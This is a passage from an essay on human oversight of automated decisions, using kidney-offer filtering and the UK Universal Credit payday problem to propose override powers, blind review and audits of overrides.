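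This is a fairly safe use of a complicated model because the match run still decides who comes first. If several centers accept, the kidney goes to the highest-ranked patient among them. A wrong prediction wastes time, and anyone can check it against the number of offers the kidney actually needed. Random checks by a person before each batch would add little.

Filters that remove patients from a match run because their centers have usually refused similar kidneys are riskier, even if the method behind them is simpler. They also save time, but a patient can lose an offer because of her center's habits and never know it. If a learned model did the filtering, she would have a stronger claim to human review of that decision than of the size of a batch. How much oversight a model needs depends more on how its mistakes affect people than on its complexity.

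### An example from welfare benefits

An automated benefits system in Britain went wrong in the way a transplant formula can. Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, counts earnings in monthly periods. If a worker was paid early because payday fell on a weekend, the system could count two months' wages in one period and none in the next. Some working parents lost money as a result, even though the wage figures and the arithmetic were correct. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government had acted irrationally by refusing to fix the problem, and the government changed the rules so that officials could move a payment to another period.

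An early payday is a good ground for an override because a payslip can prove it and it clearly affects what the rule is meant to measure. A caseworker's impression that a claimant is honest, or isn't poor, would not be a good ground. An agency that used AI to assess such claims could divide the power to override as follows.

| Who may act | What they may do | Grounds | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
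| Caseworker | Approve a claim that the system refused | A documented fact that the system left out or got wrong | A second officer, for a random sample of cases |
| Caseworker | Refer a claim that the system approved, but not refuse it | Evidence of a false statement | An officer from another team, before payment stops |
| Claimant | Ask for a new decision | Any error in the data or the result | An officer new to the case, then an independent tribunal |
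| Audit team | Suspend the system for a group of claims | A repeated error or an unexplained gap between groups | The head of the agency, who must publish the reasons |

The caseworker has more freedom to approve than to refuse because a wrong approval costs money, some of which the agency may recover, while a wrong refusal can cause a family to lose its home. This arrangement would not work for organs, or for a benefit with a fixed budget, such as a limited number of subsidized apartments, because the reviewer would also have to consider the other applicants.

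When the system marks a claim for refusal, the agency could have an officer decide the claim without seeing the system's answer, and refuse it only if the officer would too. This borrows the independent judgment from Berger and colleagues' method but replaces the tie-breaker with a rule that favors the claimant. Some claims that the system had rightly marked for refusal would be approved, so the agency should also check a sample of approvals. Apart from that check, the extra work would be limited to claims the system marked for refusal.

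Claimants should be able to ask for a review themselves, unlike transplant patients, who depend on their center to request an exception. The refusal letter would have to list the data behind the decision, because a claimant who doesn't know that the system counted two paydays in one month has no reason to send in her payslip.

The audit team should also count granted overrides by reason and by office. If hundreds are granted because of an early payday, the agency should change the rule for everyone, including those who never complained. If one office grants ten times as many overrides as another with similar claimants, the auditors should read a sample of files from both, since the office with few overrides may be making the mistakes.
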